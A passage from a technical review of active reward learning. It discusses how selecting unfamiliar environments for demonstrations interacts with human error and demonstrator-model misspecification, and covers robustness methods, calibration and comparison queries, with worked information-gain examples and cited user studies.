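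A simulation could test designed environments more severely if its demonstrators made more mistakes in environments they had not practised in. Researchers have little evidence for deciding how many more mistakes to include.

### Studies that put people in chosen situations

No published study appears to have had people demonstrate in environments selected to distinguish between reward hypotheses and then checked the inferred reward, though several come close.

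In the grids that Kasumba and colleagues redesigned, people had to plan and move, but the learner only had to tell two known goals apart. The researchers also assumed that people's behaviour stays the same over time, which would be less reasonable for someone still learning how an environment works.

In *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024), the learner chose where each demonstration should start, based on where its policy needed improvement. Eighteen people, all with some experience of machine learning, used a joystick to guide the learner from there to a fixed goal. The learner used the demonstrations to improve its policy, not to infer what the person wanted.

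Other studies did infer rewards from people, but in environments not chosen to separate hypotheses. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examined when a learner has received enough demonstrations. In the study, 11 people gave demonstrations in a grid world and a driving task, using a reward function that either the researchers assigned or the participants designed. The researchers picked tasks easy enough for people to handle but hard enough to produce some imperfect demonstrations.

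*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024) describes a study in which 26 people taught a robot to reach two goals in a grid where 20% of moves slipped sideways. Participants chose their own starting positions and knew which goal they were supposed to prefer. Showing them what the robot had learned improved their teaching. However, the performance score counted a route as successful if it ended at any goal the person had demonstrated, so a robot that had learned the preference backwards could still score 100%.

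*CRED* provides much of the plan for the missing experiment. Researchers could assign preferences in the same way, but have people steer the robot in both selected and randomly chosen environments. Comparing the results with those from simulated demonstrators in the same environments would show how much of the predicted advantage of selection remains when people make errors. The score would have to depend on whether the learner ranked the person's options correctly, and researchers would need to check separately that participants understood their assigned preferences.

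## Balancing informative environments against familiar ones

Nobody has yet run an experiment to measure how much less reliable human demonstrators become in the environments a learner selects. A designer can still calculate how far reliability can fall before a familiar environment becomes the better choice.

### How much error cancels the advantage

Suppose a learner considers two reward functions equally likely. In each of two environments, the person chooses between two options, and each reward function favours a different one. The preferred option is better by 1 in the familiar environment and by 4 in the strange one. If the options differ in value by $\Delta$, the person picks the one they prefer with probability $p$, and the expected information gain in bits is

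$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

A designer who assumes a $\beta$ of 1 in both environments expects 0.16 bits from a demonstration in the familiar environment and 0.87 bits from one in the unfamiliar environment. One bit would settle the question, so the unfamiliar environment looks far better. The next table shows what happens in the unfamiliar environment if the demonstrator's real $\beta$ is lower.

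| Real $\beta$ in the strange environment | How often the person picks the option they prefer | Information for a learner that knows $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.87 bits |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.25 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.03 bits |

The strange environment is more informative than the familiar one only if $\beta$ times the difference in value is larger there. The difference in value is four times as large in the strange environment, so the advantage disappears if $\beta$ falls to a quarter of its value in the familiar one.

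A learner that still assumes a $\beta$ of 1 doesn't account for the loss. After any single choice in the unfamiliar environment, it assigns 98% probability to the reward that the choice favors, but 27% of those choices favor the wrong one. After a wrong choice in the familiar environment, it would assign only 73% probability to the wrong reward.

If the errors are random, more demonstrations correct for them. After five choices in either environment, the majority favours the wrong reward 12% of the time. But the learner is overconfident in the unfamiliar environment, where a three-to-two split leaves it 98% sure of the majority's reward, compared with 73% in the familiar one.

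A false belief does more damage. Suppose the person misjudges what their actions do in the strange environment and picks the wrong option 70% of the time. Each choice moves the learner's log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 4, so the average shift towards the wrong reward is

$$4 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 1.6$$

Ten demonstrations in the strange environment typically add up to log-odds of 16 in favour of the wrong reward, or nearly nine million to one. Each demonstration in the familiar environment shifts the log-odds towards the right reward by only 0.46 on average, so about three and a half of them are needed to cancel one from the strange environment.

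### Why selection can magnify a wrong model

The difference of 4 gives the strange environment its high score and also determines how far the learner's belief moves after each choice there. By seeking out large differences, the learner therefore puts the person in environments where a wrong choice does the most harm.

The learner also doesn't return to the familiar environment. After one choice in the strange environment, it expects 0.09 bits of information from another choice there and 0.01 bits from a choice in the familiar one. Its model rates the strange environment as more informative whatever its current beliefs, so it never collects the demonstrations that could contradict its mistake.

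Having more environments to choose from can make this worse. An environment's score is too high when the learner overestimates how well people will perform in it, so the highest-scoring environment is especially likely to be one where the learner has made this mistake.

### What research on experimental design has found

The general approach is called Bayesian experimental design, in which researchers choose each experiment for the information they expect from it under a model. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), a review, warns that the approach can be particularly sensitive to a wrong model, because researchers use the same model to select the data and to interpret them. Occasionally this leads them to keep repeating similar experiments, which produces a poor dataset. The review adds that data gathered with a wrong model can still support correct conclusions if the later analysis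 uses a right one. In the example, a researcher who learned that $\beta$ was 0.25 could reanalyse the old choices and recover 0.16 bits from each.

The test closest to reward learning is in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022). They simulated people who accepted or refused gambles, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10. The learner chose which of 200 gambles to ask about and assumed expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its true probability. When the simulated people followed that theory, the learner learned faster by choosing questions for information gain than by picking them at random, but both methods ended up equally accurate.

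The researchers then simulated people who followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better and allows for distorted probabilities. Over 100 questions, the selected questions now led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. The harm was generally greater when the assumed theory fitted the simulated people less well.

Sloman and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted a straight line to data from a curve. The selected measurements didn't depend on earlier results, so the learner's own mistakes weren't the cause. The line fitted the rest of the curve poorly because the selected points were unrepresentative. This suggests that a designer can't avoid the problem by choosing every environment in advance.

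Results improved when Sloman and colleagues raised the assumed noise in the line-fitting test from 100 to 1,000, and selection did no worse than random sampling. They then kept the measurements selected under the lower setting and assumed the higher one only when fitting the line. The improvement was nearly identical, so it came from interpreting the data more cautiously, not from selecting different data.

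If the learner assumes a $\beta$ of 0.25 in the strange environment, each choice there moves its log-odds by 1 instead of 4. The false belief still pushes the learner the wrong way, but by 0.4 per demonstration instead of 1.6. With equal numbers of demonstrations from both environments, the learner would then lean very slightly towards the right reward.

### When selection does no harm

Selecting measurements can also work well when the model is wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) fitted a line to data with more extreme errors than the model allowed. Measurements selected with the wrong model gave an average error of 0.26, compared with 0.68 for random measurements. In a test that compared two success rates, selection made little difference (0.106 against 0.109).

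*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects both the question and the person who answers it. In simulations, its results stayed stable when the researchers added errors of up to 3 to the rationality parameters that guided selection. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that, in simulation, reducing the error in predicted preferences to 10% took 958 answers with random questions, 563 with questions selected by information gain, and 413 with the paper's own selection rule. Noise increased the advantage of selection. Accuracy eventually stopped improving when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

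In most of these harmless cases, the model was wrong about how much the answers varied but right about their average direction. The straight line and expected utility theory were wrong about the pattern itself. Noisy and mistaken people in an unfamiliar environment differ in the same way. Noise isn't entirely harmless, though. Abdulsamad and colleagues found that the standard method was badly overconfident in both of their tests.

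### Selecting questions people can answer

The selection rule matters even when the demonstrator model is right. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) criticises volume removal, a popular rule that looks for questions whose answers the robot can't predict. A robot using this rule to learn how fast it should move might ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which look the same. The paper proves that a choice between two identical paths gets the highest possible score under this rule.

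In the example, volume removal would give the familiar environment, the strange one and a coin toss equal scores. Information gain avoids this by subtracting the person's uncertainty from the robot's:

$$\underbrace{H(q \mid Q)}_{\text{robot's uncertainty}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(q \mid w, Q)\right]}_{\text{person's uncertainty}}$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $q$ is the answer, and $w$ describes the person's reward. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can easily give.

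Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in mixed order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

The formula takes the person's uncertainty from the demonstrator model, so it avoids options of nearly equal value. Like *CRED*, it does not avoid environments that people find confusing for other reasons. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the human model limits their approach.

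### Averaging over several demonstrator models

A designer who doesn't know how people will behave can list several possibilities and average over them. If $m$ is a demonstrator model and $e$ an environment, the learner predicts actions with

$$P(a \mid R, e) = \sum_m P(m)\,P(a \mid R, m, e)$$

The learner uses this average both to score environments and to interpret what the person does. The next table shows the results for a single demonstration in each environment, where the learner still assumes a $\beta$ of 1 in the familiar one.

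| What the learner considers possible in the strange environment (equal odds) | Gain, familiar | Gain, strange |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| $\beta = 1$ or $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| $\beta = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$, or a false belief that makes 70% of choices wrong | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Uncertainty about $\beta$ reduces the advantage of the unfamiliar environment, and a one-in-three chance of a false belief reverses it. With all three models, a single choice in that environment would leave the learner only 67% sure.

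How the gain is averaged matters. In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues calculate the gain separately for each setting of the human model and then average the gains. For the three models in the table, this gives 0.38 bits and selects the strange environment. Their formula scores each setting as if it were known to be the true one, which is too optimistic if the learner won't have that information.

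One experiment tested a learner that estimates both the reward and the smallest difference a person can perceive, an unknown setting in the human model. Users could answer "about equal". Across 100 simulated users, not knowing this setting slowed learning, but the learner still did better than one that forced users to pick a side.

With several demonstrations from one person, the learner has to track the reward and the person's errors together, because someone with a false belief will probably repeat the same mistake. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes the general strategy of enlarging a model to match the data more closely and learning the added parts along with the original ones. But if a person picks the left option 70% of the time in the strange environment, they might prefer left and be careless, or prefer right and be mistaken, and the learner can't tell which from more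 choices of the same kind.

Abdulsamad and colleagues avoid listing the possible errors. They select the experiment that would be most informative in the worst case, if reality could differ from the model by a limited amount. The matching update reduces the weight of every observation:

$$P(R \mid a) \propto P(R)\,P(a \mid R)^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

With an $\alpha$ of 0.25, a choice in the unfamiliar environment moves the log-odds by 1, the same amount as if the learner had assumed the right $\beta$. At its best setting, the method reduced the error in the two-rate test from 0.106 to 0.071, but it improved line fitting by only about 4%.

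Applying the same caution everywhere doesn't change which environment the learner selects. With an $\alpha$ of 0.25 in both environments, the worst-case score is 0.04 bits for the familiar one and 0.41 for the strange one. Even if the designer trusted the model completely in the familiar environment, $\alpha$ in the strange one would have to be below about 0.09 to reverse the choice. The designer has to specify that people are less predictable in strange places, because the method can't derive this from the model.

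### Limiting the distance from familiar settings

Another approach penalises environments that are too unusual. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, multiply the information gain by a factor that falls as the selected data become less like the settings where the learner will have to make predictions:

$$\text{score}(e) = \text{EIG}(e)\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{D(\text{history} + e,\ \text{target})}{D(\text{history},\ \text{target})}\right)$$

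EIG is the expected information gain, $D$ is the distance between two collections of settings, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. If adding the familiar environment would halve the distance to the target and adding the strange one would increase it by 20%, the rule would select the familiar environment for any $\lambda$ above about 0.74.

The penalty follows from a bound on the prediction error. The bound grows in proportion to the largest ratio of a setting's frequency in later use to its frequency in training. If a robot will spend 90% of its time in familiar kitchens but only 10% of the demonstrations come from them, the ratio is at least 9. If the learner always selects the strange environment, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

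The "target" environments are those where the robot will work, which may not be ones the person knows. If they are unfamiliar, the penalty pushes the learner towards unfamiliar environments. A designer who wants to limit human error would have to measure distance from the environments the person has practised in, which Tang and colleagues did not test.

Their experiments also show that a representative dataset isn't always best. They used a wrong model to fit a curve, locate sources of sound and predict drug levels in the blood. Adding the penalty improved on plain information gain in the first two tests. An extended rule did best in all three by also favouring places where errors in the estimate were likely to offset errors in the model. In the sound and drug tests, this rule selected the least representative data of any method. A designer who doesn't know which way people's errors go would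 have trouble relying on such offsets.

Sometimes the designer can avoid the trade-off. The method in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* can choose an environment's dynamics, but its experiments changed only the person's starting position. A new starting point in a kitchen the person already knows might reveal a preference without requiring them to learn anything.

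### When to pay for practice

A designer can also try to improve the demonstrations. If practice raised a person's $\beta$ in the strange environment from 0.25 to 1, each demonstration would provide more than five times as much information. But under the model in which $\beta$ grows with the square root of the number of trials, a fourfold rise takes sixteen times as many trials, so someone who reached 0.25 on the 10th trial would reach 1 on the 160th.

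The reaching experiments and the Lunar Lander study suggest that tasks differ widely in how much practice they need. No study described here has measured how much the inferred reward improves when demonstrators practice in a selected environment.

Bıyık and colleagues offer a way to include costs. They subtract the cost $c(Q)$ of each question from its information gain and stop when even the best question has a negative score:

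$$\max_Q\; I(w; q \mid Q) - c(Q) < 0$$

They prove that stopping at this point is optimal, because no later question is expected to gain more than the best one available now. That argument fails if people improve with practice. Suppose a demonstration in the strange environment carries a penalty of 0.3 bits and no other environment is available. At a $\beta$ of 0.25 the score is −0.14, so the learner would stop. After enough practice to raise $\beta$ to 1, the score would be 0.57. A designer therefore needs to compare the burden of practice with the value of all the demonstrations that follow it.

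### Calibration with known rewards

Researchers can also use practice to measure a person's errors if they assign the goal. Over ten choices with a known reward in the strange environment, a person with a $\beta$ of 1 would typically make about ten correct choices, a person with a $\beta$ of 0.25 about seven, and the person with the false belief about three. A researcher who suspected a false belief after five or fewer correct choices would wrongly suspect the noisy person 10% of the time and miss the person with the false belief 5% of the time.

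This distinguishes a careless person who prefers left from a mistaken one who prefers right. Doing so is much easier than measuring $\beta$ precisely, which can take a hundred choices or more.

Calibration has better evidence than practice, because Ghosal and colleagues tested it with people and Reddy and colleagues tested it in simulation. Ghosal and colleagues describe their calibration phase as a simple research tool. They suggest that, outside research, a learner could estimate $\beta$ from ordinary feedback by averaging over the possible rewards. That would remove the need for extra demonstrations but bring back the problem of separating $\beta$ from the scale of the reward.

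Calibration demonstrations provide no information about the person's own reward. If the person gave ten demonstrations in the familiar environment instead, a typical result would be seven that favor the right answer and three that favor the wrong one, which would give the right answer a 98% probability. Calibration is therefore worthwhile mainly when the designer will use the unfamiliar environment many times, or when no familiar environment reveals the preference.

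### Telling people what the learner lacks

Sometimes the learner needs a better demonstration of one particular thing. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person teaches a robot to carry coffee and keeps the cup upright, but passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. To represent this, the demonstrator model gives each feature $i$ of a path $\tau$ its own rationality parameter:

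$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the amount of the feature, such as distance from the laptop, and $\theta_i$ is how much the person values it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about $\theta_i$.

The method first looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. The robot then names such a feature, says it is uncertain how to handle it, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assumes a high $\beta_i$ for the named feature and a low one for the others, and it assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations.

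Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, which they moved by hand. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions, in varying order. The results table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's learned behaviour, with the range of possible rewards scaled to 1.

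| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward | Workload (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 |
| Showed how it would currently do the task | −0.016 | 28.3 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 | 25.6 |

Naming the feature led to a significantly better reward than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the gain was only about 2% of the range. Workload didn't differ significantly. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance.

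Most of the gain came from how the learner interpreted the demonstrations. When the researchers gave every feature the same weight, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, much like the others. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation still matters, because without it there is no good reason to assume that the person was attending to the explained feature.

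After the robot named a feature, people in most cases controlled the others less tightly, as we would expect if they were concentrating on the named one. A learner that gave all the features equal weight could wrongly infer that they didn't care about spilling the coffee. An explanation can therefore introduce a new error if the demonstrator model isn't changed to match.

The wording was also ambiguous. Some people responded to "distance to the laptop" by moving as far away as possible, while others showed a safe working distance and came closer than before. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. They always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong. It also can't isolate the effect of practice, because everyone practised with the robot in every condition.

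### Comparisons in place of demonstrations

Asking for another demonstration gives more work to someone who has already had difficulty. Comparisons avoid errors of planning and control, and people in the *CRED* study found comparisons from designed environments easy to make. Comparisons are also more informative than demonstrations when people are inconsistent, so Ghosal and colleagues advise against making it a rule to start with demonstrations and use comparisons only to refine the result.

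*Asking Smarter Questions* starts with imperfect demonstrations, then uses comparisons to learn about the features the person neglected. It keeps what the learner inferred about well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have little value. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so ordinary information gain selects questions about them. In simulation, this improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions, compared with standard question selection. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a task with two neglected features.

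The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In simulation, this helped at first, but when only one feature was missing, performance peaked early and then declined. The person's answers kept teaching the robot about that feature but not how to balance it against the other features. Explanations may need to cover more features as the robot's uncertainty falls.

Twelve people then tested both changes in the coffee task, answering ten questions for each of two neglected features in every condition. The revised starting belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload. As in the other study, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis. Some participants liked having one feature to focus on, but others weren't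 sure how much weight to give it or preferred to decide for themselves how to balance the features.

The researchers compared these participants with the people who had moved the robot arm in the earlier study. Physical demand was clearly lower for comparisons (3.8) than for demonstrations (31.7). Overall workload did not differ significantly (17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations), and most of that gap came from physical effort. Judging paths may therefore take about as much thought as demonstrating them.

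Another drawback of comparisons is that a robot has to show people bad behaviour as well as good. The researchers showed the paths in simulation because carrying out arbitrary ones on a real robot would be unsafe. Filtering out the dangerous paths would leave only acceptable behaviour, and a reward model that learns from only acceptable behaviour tends to overrate behaviour people would reject.
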